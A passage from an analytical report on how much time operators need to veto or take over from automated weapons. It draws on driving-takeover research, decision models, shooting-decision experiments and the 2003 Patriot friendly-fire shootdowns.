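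*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel et al., 2016) measured how long drivers need to regain awareness of hazards. One group drove a simulator throughout, while the others took over from automation 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard, such as a place where a pedestrian might step out. Drivers who took over from automation needed at least 8 seconds to spot the hazard as accurately as those who drove throughout. That is about three times the average time to a first action in the meta-analysis.

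*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) examined what people learn during those seconds. In the experiment, 34 participants watched animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars. After each clip, they placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked each as slower than their own car, equally fast or faster.

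In the study by Lu and colleagues, participants' count of the cars stopped improving after about 7 seconds, and their placement of them after about 12. Their judgement of relative speed was still improving at 20 seconds. Lu and colleagues suggest that people have to find the cars before they can follow how the cars move. In Endsley's terms, the participants perceived the scene well before they had the information they needed for projection, which means predicting what the scene will do next.

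These results may understate how long a real takeover takes, because the participants were already watching the screen and had no other task. They may also overstate it, because a driver can avoid the car in front without knowing about every other car. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding, since those who said they had too little time or found the task difficult did not necessarily reproduce the scene less accurately. An operator may therefore feel ready without being ready, so asking crews whether they had enough time is a weak test of a veto window.

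Drivers take longer still to regain full control. Lu and colleagues cite simulator research suggesting that they may need up to 20 or even 40 seconds to stabilise the car completely. Taking over an air battle also involves a series of decisions after the first one, although a missile operator has no vehicle to stabilise.

Liang and colleagues therefore divide the time a car should allow into the expected takeover time and a buffer. Across ten studies that recommended how much time to give drivers, they calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds, so more than two-thirds of the recommended time comes after the driver's first action. The recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers tested different situations and judged success differently. Experiments often use seven seconds, but one of the first to do so found that drivers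 still had low situation awareness.

More time does not always help. Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over better when they have more time than they need, but may do worse if the request comes much too early. A driver who sees no reason for the request may treat it as a false alarm. A missile crew asked to check every distant track could do the same.

### One person and several vehicles

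An operator who supervises several drones may be watching the wrong one when an emergency begins. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, by Crandall and Goodrich, describes how a robot becomes less effective the longer its operator neglects it. A remotely steered robot fails almost as soon as the operator looks away, while a fully autonomous one is unaffected by neglect but less capable at its best. Crandall and Goodrich compare neglect to the signal delays that led Sheridan and Ferrell to supervisory control, since turning to a second robot delays the operator's control of the first.

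Researchers estimate fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can operate, from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it before leaving it alone again.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can run alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to six others while it runs, for a fan-out of 7.

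The engineers Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell argued that this formula is too optimistic because vehicles also have to wait. A drone may wait during the interaction itself, while the operator works out what to do. It may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another drone. It may also wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and does not realise that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added these waiting times to the interaction time:

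fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, the same operator can manage only four drones, since 120 divided by 40 is 3. Waiting times probably also grow as the operator takes on more vehicles.

Even the corrected figure is of little use for emergencies, because both formulas describe routine work in which vehicles take turns. Seven drones that each need 20 seconds of attention in every 140 would occupy the operator completely. If two of them had an emergency at once, the second would wait at least 20 seconds, twice as long as the operator had for the fast missile.

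The experiment in which participants could handle 16 missiles also measured routine work. Chen and colleagues report that this limit was consistent with studies in which air traffic controllers could manage 17 aircraft, but that other researchers found lower limits for drones. One person can supervise fewer vehicles when each needs more manual control.

Sellner, Heger and colleagues, in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, tested how people catch up with a robot they have not been watching. Their 32 participants played a video game until a construction robot needed help. They then had to identify which of seven problems it had, using either a still image or a replay of the last 5, 10 or 20 seconds.

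Participants answered fastest with 5 to 10 seconds of replay, even though their response time included watching the whole replay. They took longer with a still image because it gave them less information. They were most accurate with 20 seconds of replay, but also slower. An operator with a 10-second veto window would not have time to watch the 20-second replay.

### Do driving times apply to weapons?

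Weapons operators may well be slower than drivers to take over. A driver who looks up sees the road, whereas a missile operator sees symbols and may have to check the data behind them. A car's takeover request also alerts the driver to a problem, but a battery that has misidentified an aircraft gives no such warning. Many drivers can slow down first to gain time to think, but an operator who holds fire may let a missile through. The operator may also need permission from a headquarters, and waiting for a reply could take longer than the whole takeover in a car.

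In other ways, weapons operators have an advantage over drivers. They usually sit at their consoles with the controls in reach, so they lose less time than a driver who has to put down a phone or move their hands to the wheel. Their screens can also display an object's speed, which drivers took longest to judge in the motorway clips, although the displayed speed may be wrong.

Training probably helps as well. *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* reports that 20 drivers on roads near San Francisco resumed control faster as they gained experience. Complex systems take much more practice. Sellner and colleagues found that novices controlling their construction robots were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training. Crews can also divide the work, with one person checking the IFF reply while another watches the track, but they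 then have to tell each other what they find, which also takes time.

Military simulations are closer to the task but have not measured how long someone needs to take over after automation has been running the battle. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment in which participants chose the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to attack it. They decided faster when software reliably recommended a choice, but were less accurate when its advice was wrong.

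The general pattern in the driving results probably applies to weapons. People are likely to take over more slowly when they have been doing something else and faster when they expect to intervene, and they are likely to act before they fully understand the situation. The exact times are much less likely to apply, because the tasks differ so much.

Still, the driving results give a rough sense of scale. With 60 seconds to deal with the slower missile, an operator who needed as long as these drivers would have time to study the situation, perhaps consult someone, and act. With 10 seconds, they could easily press a button, but if recognising a hazard took 8 seconds, as in the study by Samuel and colleagues, only 2 seconds would remain to decide, act and wait for the system to respond.

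Very little direct data on takeover times for weapons is public. Armed forces may well time their crews in exercises, but they have good reason to keep the results secret, since an enemy could use them to plan attacks too fast for the defenders. The most useful measurement would be how long an experienced crew takes to stop a wrong engagement when no alarm alerts them and the system has worked well for a long time.

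## What mistakes do people make when they have to hurry?

Operators who run short of time have to act on part of the evidence. They can go wrong in four ways.

| Error | What happens | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Firing wrongly | The operator orders or approves a shot at a friendly or civilian aircraft | People in the aircraft |
| Failing to stop a wrong shot | The weapon begins a mistaken attack and the operator lets it continue | People in the aircraft |
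| Stopping a right shot | The operator vetoes an attack on a real missile | People the battery protects |
| Freezing | The operator makes no decision before the time runs out | Depends on the mode |

If an operator freezes, the mode the weapon is in determines what happens. Observers cannot easily tell whether the operator has panicked or is still thinking.

### Trading accuracy for speed

Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model to describe quick choices between two options. It assumes that a person gathers evidence bit by bit and keeps a running total. For an air-defence operator, signs of a missile push the total up and signs of an aircraft push it down. Each sign is partly unreliable, so the total fluctuates. The operator decides to fire if the total reaches an upper threshold and to hold fire if it reaches a lower one.

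The model has three quantities. The drift, v, is the average strength of the evidence per unit of time, and s is the amount of noise in it. The thresholds lie at a distance a above and below the starting point, so a is the amount of evidence the person demands. If the person starts out unbiased, then

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²)

In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006), Bogacz, Brown and colleagues explain that no other procedure is faster on average for the same accuracy. Even an ideal decision-maker therefore has to give up some accuracy to decide faster. The next table shows how much, with v and s both set to 1 and time in arbitrary units.

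| Evidence demanded (a) | Mean decision time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 2% |

Extra time reduces error by less and less. Raising a from 0.5 to 1 adds about half a unit of time and removes 15 percentage points of error. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds more than twice as much time but removes only 10 points.

Poor evidence also increases errors. If a confusing display halves the drift, an operator who demands the same amount of evidence (a = 1) takes longer to decide and makes errors in 27 per cent of cases instead of 12.

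### When the window closes

These formulas apply when people can take as long as they need, but a veto window limits their time. If the window closes at time 1, a careful operator (a = 1) will still be undecided in about 25 per cent of cases, and the weapon's mode will then determine the outcome. A hasty operator (a = 0.5) will almost always have decided by then.

| Operator and mode | Weapon fires on a harmless aircraft | Weapon does not fire at a real missile |
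|---|---|---|
| Careful, automatic mode | 34% | 9% |
| Careful, semi-automatic mode | 9% | 34% |
| Hasty, either mode | 27% | 27% |

In automatic mode, the hasty operator lets fewer wrong shots through than the careful one, who is often still thinking when the weapon fires. But the hasty operator also stops three times as many correct shots.

Hurrying can therefore be sensible when time is short. In this example, the lack of time causes errors even if the operator refuses to hurry, though critics blame haste. The operator is mostly choosing which errors to risk. In semi-automatic mode, the careful operator rarely fires on a harmless aircraft but fails to engage a third of the missiles.

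### Expecting an attack

An operator who has just heard that missiles are on the way doesn't start out neutral. In the model, this expectation moves the starting point towards the threshold for firing. Bogacz and colleagues give the ideal size of the shift, where p is the probability that the object is hostile:

shift = (s²/2v) ln(p / (1 − p))

If 73 per cent of objects are hostile, and v and s are again 1, the ideal shift is about 0.5. With a = 1 and no deadline, an operator who starts there misses 3 per cent of missiles, down from 12 per cent without the shift, but decides to fire on 36 per cent of harmless aircraft, up from 12 per cent.

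These false alarms are also fast, taking 0.42 units of time on average, compared with 0.99 for correct decisions to hold fire. The total begins so close to the firing threshold that a little misleading evidence can push it over. An operator may therefore decide to fire quickly and confidently only because they expected an attack.

The shift makes sense if the expectation is right. With 73 per cent of objects hostile, the overall error rate stays at 12 per cent and the mean decision time falls from 0.76 to 0.53. If only one object in a hundred is hostile, an operator with the same expectation will wrongly decide to fire on about 35 of every hundred objects. American Patriot crews went to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks and instead had mostly friendly aircraft overhead, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

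People seem to adjust their starting points in roughly this way. Bogacz and colleagues found that estimates from three laboratory experiments were closer to the ideal formula than to a rival formula that predicts half the shift. The ideal formula implies that people should rely more on their expectations when the evidence is poor, so a wrong expectation is most dangerous when the display is hard to read.

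### Decisions to shoot under a deadline

Psychologists have tested the model on decisions to fire handguns rather than missiles. In *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (2017), Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson analysed four experiments with 318 white students. A man appeared on a screen holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone or wallet, and participants had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot" within a fixed time.

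Participants earned 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. To maximize their points, they should shoot whenever they think the chance of a gun is more than one in three. Consistent with this, their estimated starting point was closer to shooting than to not shooting in all four experiments.

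Pleskac and colleagues then estimated how far apart the participants had set their thresholds. This distance corresponds to 2a in the formulas.

| Time allowed | Participants | Distance between thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 850 ms | 56 | 1.36 |
| 750 ms | 38 | 1.10 |
| 630 ms | 116 | 1.04 |
| 630 ms | 108 | 0.99 |

As the model predicts, people with less time decided with less evidence. Those with 750 milliseconds shot about 11 per cent of the unarmed men. The 108 participants with 630 milliseconds shot about 30 per cent of the unarmed men and failed to shoot 23 per cent of the armed men. The experiments differed in other ways, so the shorter time limit may not explain the whole difference.

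Shorter deadlines were also associated with weaker evidence per unit of time. In the simplest version of the model, hurrying changes only how much evidence people require before deciding. If hurrying also makes them worse at taking in what they see, a short window reduces accuracy more than the formulas predict.

These experiments were mainly about racial bias. With 630 milliseconds to respond, the 108 participants shot 31 per cent of unarmed Black men and 28 per cent of unarmed white men. The man's race affected how they read the object in his hand, not how close they were to shooting at the start. *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* reports a similar result for 659 Milwaukee police officers, who used realistic handguns to respond to video scenarios. They were more likely to mistakenly shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones,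 but only when the suspects were not behaving antagonistically. This difference also arose as the officers took in the evidence, not from an initial bias.

More time may not cure a bias in how someone reads the evidence, because that bias affects every new piece of it, whereas a biased starting point counts for less as evidence builds up.

A false warning can produce the second kind of bias. In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (2018), Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac had 102 students and 51 police officers do a similar task with a 650-millisecond limit. Before half the trials, a message said that the suspect was armed, which was true three times out of four. Participants erred in 20 per cent of trials when the message was false and 16 per cent when it was true.

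The warning moved the starting point away from shooting, the opposite of what Johnson and colleagues had expected. It also changed how participants read the evidence, so that a harmless object gave them less reason to hold fire. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people who have been warned stop exploring and look for confirmation. Of all these experiments, this one most resembles the case of an operator whose software has labelled an aircraft as a missile.

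A separate experiment with 102 female students tested the effect of changing the rewards. When the points favoured shooting, participants shot 39 per cent of unarmed men and failed to shoot 19 per cent of armed ones. When the points favoured restraint, they shot 21 per cent of unarmed men and failed to shoot 40 per cent of armed ones. This time the starting point moved as the model predicts, and the rewards also changed how participants read the evidence. Commanders who punish one kind of error much more than the other may therefore see more of the error they punish less.

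Fear probably leads to more mistakes. *The Anxiety Bias*, a newsletter article, describes an experiment in which 36 police officers shot surrendering suspects about 55 per cent more often when the researchers had made them anxious. An operator who believes a missile is coming would probably be anxious too. However, a newsletter's summary is weaker evidence than the other studies here.

We can learn little about missile crews from the percentages in these experiments, because someone identifying a phone has less than a second and one thing to look at, while an operator may have ten seconds and several sources to check. People with that much time can work faster by skipping some of the information. In 1988, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson reported that people choosing between gambles worked faster and somewhat more selectively under moderate time pressure, and also switched to simpler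 strategies when the pressure was severe. A missile operator who did the same might check an object's speed and height but never look for its IFF reply.

### Why operators agree with the machine

Sharkey explains hurried errors with the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made popular. Deliberation needs attention and memory, so stress or pressure to decide quickly can easily disrupt it. Automatic thinking starts first, and people need some time to override it. Sharkey concludes that an operator who has only a short time to veto can rely on little besides automatic thinking.

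Sharkey describes four weaknesses of automatic thinking. People settle on one answer and suppress doubt, so they treat an ambiguous object that looks like a target as a target. They also invent intentions that fit a story, and might take muckrakes being loaded on to a truck for rifles. They accept suggestions and then favour evidence that confirms them, which is how Sharkey explains automation bias. Finally, they ignore missing evidence. They may take a man firing a rifle for a fighter because they have not looked round and seen the wolf attacking his goats.

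All four could affect the operator watching the slow "missile". The operator may accept the label, see an attack in a course that happens to lead towards the airfield, explain away the odd speed, and not ask why there is no IFF reply.

For experimental evidence, Sharkey relies on a 2006 study by Mary Cummings. She tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight and allocating them to targets. The computer made recommendations for operators to approve, which is level 3 on Sharkey's scale. When the recommendations were wrong, these operators were significantly less accurate. Sharkey does not say how many people took part or how much their accuracy fell.

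The Tomahawk result supports the claim that people follow bad advice from a computer. Participants also did so in the experiment on choosing enemy units that Parasuraman and colleagues describe. The Tomahawk result is weaker support for the claim about short veto windows, because Cummings's operators were approving the computer's advice rather than vetoing it, and Sharkey reports no comparison between long and short deadlines. A better test would give operators the same wrong advice with either 10 or 60 seconds to veto it. If they accepted it equally often, the main problem would be trust in the machine, and extra time alone would help little.

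A larger and more recent experiment suggests that this trust depends on how much people know about AI. In a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults from nine countries identified aircraft with the help of advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so trained crews may behave differently. But training has not always prevented the problem. In 2003, a Patriot operator approved a mistaken shot "without independent scrutiny" of the information available, according to a report that Brookings quotes.

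People can also trust other people too readily. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No software had recommended the shot. Ramos thinks a system that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped, though he still wants a person to make the decision. He was exhausted as well as under threat, so we can't tell from his account how much of the error came from haste.

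Some psychologists reject the division of the mind into two systems. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that the supposed features of automatic thinking, such as being fast, unintentional and hard to control, often do not occur together. The shooting experiments give their view some support. Pleskac and colleagues found that participants in some conditions demanded more evidence before deciding whether to shoot a Black man, perhaps to control their own prejudice. They did this in well under a second, which on Sharkey's account is too little time for anything but automatic thinking.

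In the drift-diffusion model, accuracy improves as people take longer, with no point at which deliberation switches on. But Sharkey's practical warning doesn't depend on there being two systems. In the experiment with false warnings, hurried people interpreted the evidence to fit what they had just been told, whatever the mechanism.

### Experts who decide quickly

Experts often decide well without much time. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions they had made at fires. They had seldom compared options. Usually they recognised the situation as a familiar type, which brought a suitable action to mind. They imagined how it would work out and, if they foresaw no problem, went ahead. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

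In the model, experts get stronger evidence from the same scene. If an operator's drift is 2 instead of 1, with a = 1, the error rate falls from 12 per cent to 2 per cent and the mean decision time falls from 0.76 to 0.48. The trade-off between speed and accuracy still exists, but it does much less harm.

The police officers in the experiment on warnings partly fit this description. They made errors in 15 per cent of trials, compared with 21 per cent for the students, mainly because they were better at telling guns from harmless objects. They were only slightly more cautious. They responded about 50 milliseconds later than the students, which Johnson and colleagues attribute mostly to slower movements, perhaps because the officers were older. In 1988, Klein and two colleagues similarly reported that playing chess at high speed harmed the moves of masters less than those of weaker players.

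Klein also studied an air defence case from February 1991. An officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester became convinced within seconds that a radar contact was an Iraqi missile, although it was moving much like the American aircraft that had been returning along the same route. The ship shot it down, and he was right. He could not properly explain how he had known, but Klein concluded that he had probably noticed how late the contact appeared on his radar, a sign that it was flying lower than the aircraft.

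The case shows that fast recognition can work in an air battle, but not how often it does. Another officer might have felt just as sure and shot down an American aircraft.

Klein and Kahneman had long disagreed about intuition, but in a joint 2009 paper they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The surroundings must contain regular cues to what is going on, and the person must have practised for a long time with feedback on whether they were right. Fire commanders attend many fires and soon see the results of their choices. Most air-defence crews see few real attacks, and in a simulator they learn the cues its designers thought to include. Their intuition is therefore least trustworthy in a new kind of failure, though it may feel just as convincing.

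### When waiting costs more

A wrong shot is not always a bad decision. Suppose that wrongly shooting down a jet would kill its crew of two, and that a missile would kill 20 people at the airfield. If the interceptor always hits and only lives count, the operator should fire when

probability of a missile > 2 / (2 + 20)

or about 9 per cent. In eleven cases at exactly this probability, firing every time would on average kill 20 people in ten jets, and holding fire every time would kill 20 people on the ground. Anything higher favours firing. An operator who followed this rule perfectly would still sometimes shoot down friendly jets, and unlimited calm would not prevent it unless the extra time also brought better evidence.

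The same calculation can favour holding fire. If the object might be an airliner with 200 people on board, the operator should be about 91 per cent sure it is a missile before firing. A crew therefore needs to ask what else the object could be, which is easy to forget in a hurry once the screen shows "missile".

Larry Lewis, an analyst whom Brookings cites, recommends "tactical patience", in which armed forces accept more risk to uncrewed systems and use the extra time to find out whether a threat is real, for instance by moving closer. This is good advice when the enemy can destroy only a machine, but a crew defending an occupied airfield would be risking other people's lives by waiting.

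Past cases are a poor guide to how often operators wait too long. A mistaken shot leaves a wreck and usually leads to an inquiry, but when a missile gets through because someone hesitated, it can look like an ordinary successful attack.

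## What went wrong in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003?

The two Patriot shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq are a standard example in arguments about supervised weapons, but different things went wrong in each, and later accounts have revised some of the reported facts.

### How a crew supervises a battery

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van in which two soldiers sit side by side. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), one of them, the tactical control officer, identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, while the other, the tactical control assistant, helps gather information about each track and fires the missile. Several batteries report to a battalion command post, where a tactical director can give them orders.

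The computer classifies each track by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF query. Its labels include "tactical ballistic missile", a rocket that arcs up and falls on a ground target, and "anti-radiation missile", which homes in on radar signals. If a battery detects an anti-radiation missile approaching, its crew has reason to think the battery is the target.

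Bertuccelli gives rough times for the steps in dealing with a ballistic missile. Detecting the launch takes about 20 seconds. The officer then needs 10 to 60 seconds to check the launch, the predicted point of impact and the target's identity. Choosing a launcher and loading the interceptor's data takes another 20 seconds. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, compared with a flight time of three to four minutes for the shorter-range Iraqi missiles.

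A Patriot crew must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system launches unless the crew vetoes it. The crew can also abort an interceptor in flight. John Hawley, an Army psychologist and the lead author of the 2005 primer on automation, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where traffic is denser and harder to identify. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its practice in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with ballistic missiles were too fast and complex for people to run step by step. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement.

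The rules in 2003 let a battery fire in self-defence without asking anyone. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew even that permission. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since there is often no time to ask before a ballistic missile lands.

### Eleven engagements

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. The Army did not fully explain why crews did not engage every Iraqi missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

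A third friendly-fire incident involved an aircraft attacking a Patriot battery.

| Date in 2003 | What happened | What the people firing believed the target was | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March | A Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado | An anti-radiation missile | 2 |
| 25 March | An American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar | An enemy missile system | 0 |
| 2 April | A Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18 | A ballistic missile | 1 |

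Sharkey gives the date as 2004, the year the British and American militaries published summaries of their findings. Sources also disagree about the day the Tornado was lost, partly because it was already 23 March in Kuwait.

Two of the 11 engagements were wrong, a rate of 18 per cent that alarmed the Army. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile the crews engaged. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. The Defense Science Board concluded that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust it, suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

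### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

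The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, received no reply and launched, following their rules of engagement.

Patriot wrongly classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile because its classification criteria were too broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and a jet descending to land could meet the criteria. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

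IFF should have corrected the label, but both the Tornado and the battery had problems with it. The Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted queries. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes it needed to check for it. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes would have made no difference if the fault had disabled the whole transponder.

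The crew also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to reach their battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a crew with the wider air picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. The inquiry called them fully trained, but said that their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on those in Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

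Some early accounts blamed the airmen. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) relayed a report that the Tornado had missed a zone set aside for friendly aircraft entering Kuwait, and other press reports suggested its crew had not switched on their IFF. The inquiry found that the crew had followed the published speed and height procedures and had not turned the IFF off. The people who wrote those procedures had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

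It is unclear which mode the battery was in. Bertuccelli writes that the shootdowns are believed to have happened in automatic mode. According to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile and had time to decide whether to engage, which sounds more like semi-automatic mode. If so, the crew wrongly approved a shot rather than running out of time to veto one, and the Tornado shootdown is a poor example of the danger Sharkey uses it to illustrate.

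### Would waiting have saved it?

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. There is good reason to believe this, because the aircraft began to match the criteria only when it started its descent, and to land it would have had to slow down and level off, which a missile diving at a radar would not do. The inquiry also had the aircraft's data recorder. However, the public evidence does not prove the conclusion, since the inquiry's summary does not state how long the crew would have had to wait, or whether anyone ran the flight path through the Patriot software to check.

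If the inquiry is right, waiting would have helped by giving the software more data, even if the crew had learned nothing new. But waiting was safe only because there was no missile, and a crew who believed one was heading for their own radar had a strong reason not to wait the full minute.

The crews might have doubted the "anti-radiation missile" label without waiting. Such missiles usually come from aircraft, and the Iraqi air force was not flying, as the physicist Theodore Postol pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Training on the threats in Iraq could have taught crews to make that connection in a few seconds.

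### One minute or ten seconds?

According to the inquiry, the crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage", and FlightGlobal reports less than a minute. But ARI, an American policy group, writes in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the operator had "less than ten seconds from detection to kinetic contact". ARI repeats this figure in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, where it argues for a guaranteed minimum of five seconds.

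ARI credits the figure to *Patriot Wars*, but the body of that report does not contain it. The figure probably comes from Hawley's 2007 report, which says that decision times against ballistic missiles are very short and gives "less than 10 seconds" for the Tornado. Hawley does not explain how he got this number, and the computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, not a ballistic one.

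Mary Cummings gave a similar figure a year earlier in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), writing that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. She cited a 2003 document from the Army command responsible for the batteries.

| Source | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | About 1 minute | Time the crew had to decide |
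| FlightGlobal | Less than 1 minute | Time the crew had to decide |
| *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* | 10 seconds | Time to veto the computer's solution |
| Hawley, 2007 | Less than 10 seconds | Decision time |
| ARI | Less than 10 seconds | Detection to impact |

ARI's version is almost certainly wrong, because it gives a decision time as the length of the whole engagement. FlightGlobal puts the range at 25 kilometres. The interceptor would have had to average more than two kilometres per second to cover that distance in ten seconds, even with the Tornado flying towards it, and nobody would have had time to detect the aircraft, send an IFF query or decide. At the 900 metres per second assumed in the warship example, the interceptor's flight alone would have taken more than 20 seconds.

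Hawley's own figure is harder to dismiss because he had read documents from the military's inquiries that are not public. He and the British inquiry may have measured different things. The crew could have had a minute available but fired within ten seconds of seeing the missile symbol, as their training to engage early would encourage. No public source confirms this, but if it is true, the crew left most of the available time unused, and their training was more at fault than the speed of the engagement.

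For now, the inquiry's figure is better to use because the inquiry had the flight data and witness statements from both countries and stated exactly what it was measuring.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, Patriot units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to ready.

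The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's findings on the shootdown of Lieutenant Nathan White. Just after midnight on 2 April, he was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala in central Iraq. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and the battalion command post also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile heading for its own position. The matching reports made all three crews more confident that the missile was real.

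According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready allowed the system to fire at once. Hawley writes that the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, gives a similar account in his 2018 book *Army of None*, but he also wrote the preface to *Patriot Wars*, so his account may not be independent of Hawley's. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), published 13 years before *Patriot Wars*, provides better support. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown. Unnamed sources told him that an officer at the command post ordered the battery to bring its launchers up, which set off an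 automated launch of two missiles.

By contrast, Central Command's summary, as reported by the Post, states that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, which would mean that someone intended to fire. A short public summary could easily describe an order that caused a launch as an order to launch. But Riggs also reports that another battery held its fire that night "despite orders to launch", so the command post may have given explicit launch orders as well. Nobody can replay the engagement because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

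Hawley's account is probably right, because he had studied the inquiry documents and Riggs had reported the same sequence long before. That makes the F/A-18 shootdown the clearest known case of someone changing a weapon's state in a hurry without understanding its mode. The director was also at a different post from the crews whose mode mattered. The new precaution had made this mistake easier, since readying a launcher had become the last step before firing. The Army later replaced that precaution with a setting that requires operators to consent to each engagement, as Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

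### What extra time did that night

The battery's crew could have called up the track's flight data to see whether its speed matched a missile's or an aircraft's. Riggs says the missiles launched before anyone could check.

About 100 miles to the south, another crew saw the second F/A-18's label change from unknown target to ballistic missile on their screen. They were further from the supposed threat and had more time, so they examined the flight data and did not fire. This is unusually direct evidence that time helps, because both crews had the same equipment and saw a similar false label on the same night. But the account comes from unnamed sources, and the two crews may have differed in other ways.

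The next day, the crew of the battery that had shot down White's aircraft saw 15 ballistic missiles on their screen at once. They had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but they held back because they no longer trusted the system. Sources told Riggs that the tracks were probably friendly aircraft. This time the crew's distrust protected the aircraft, but holding fire would have been disastrous if the missiles had been real.

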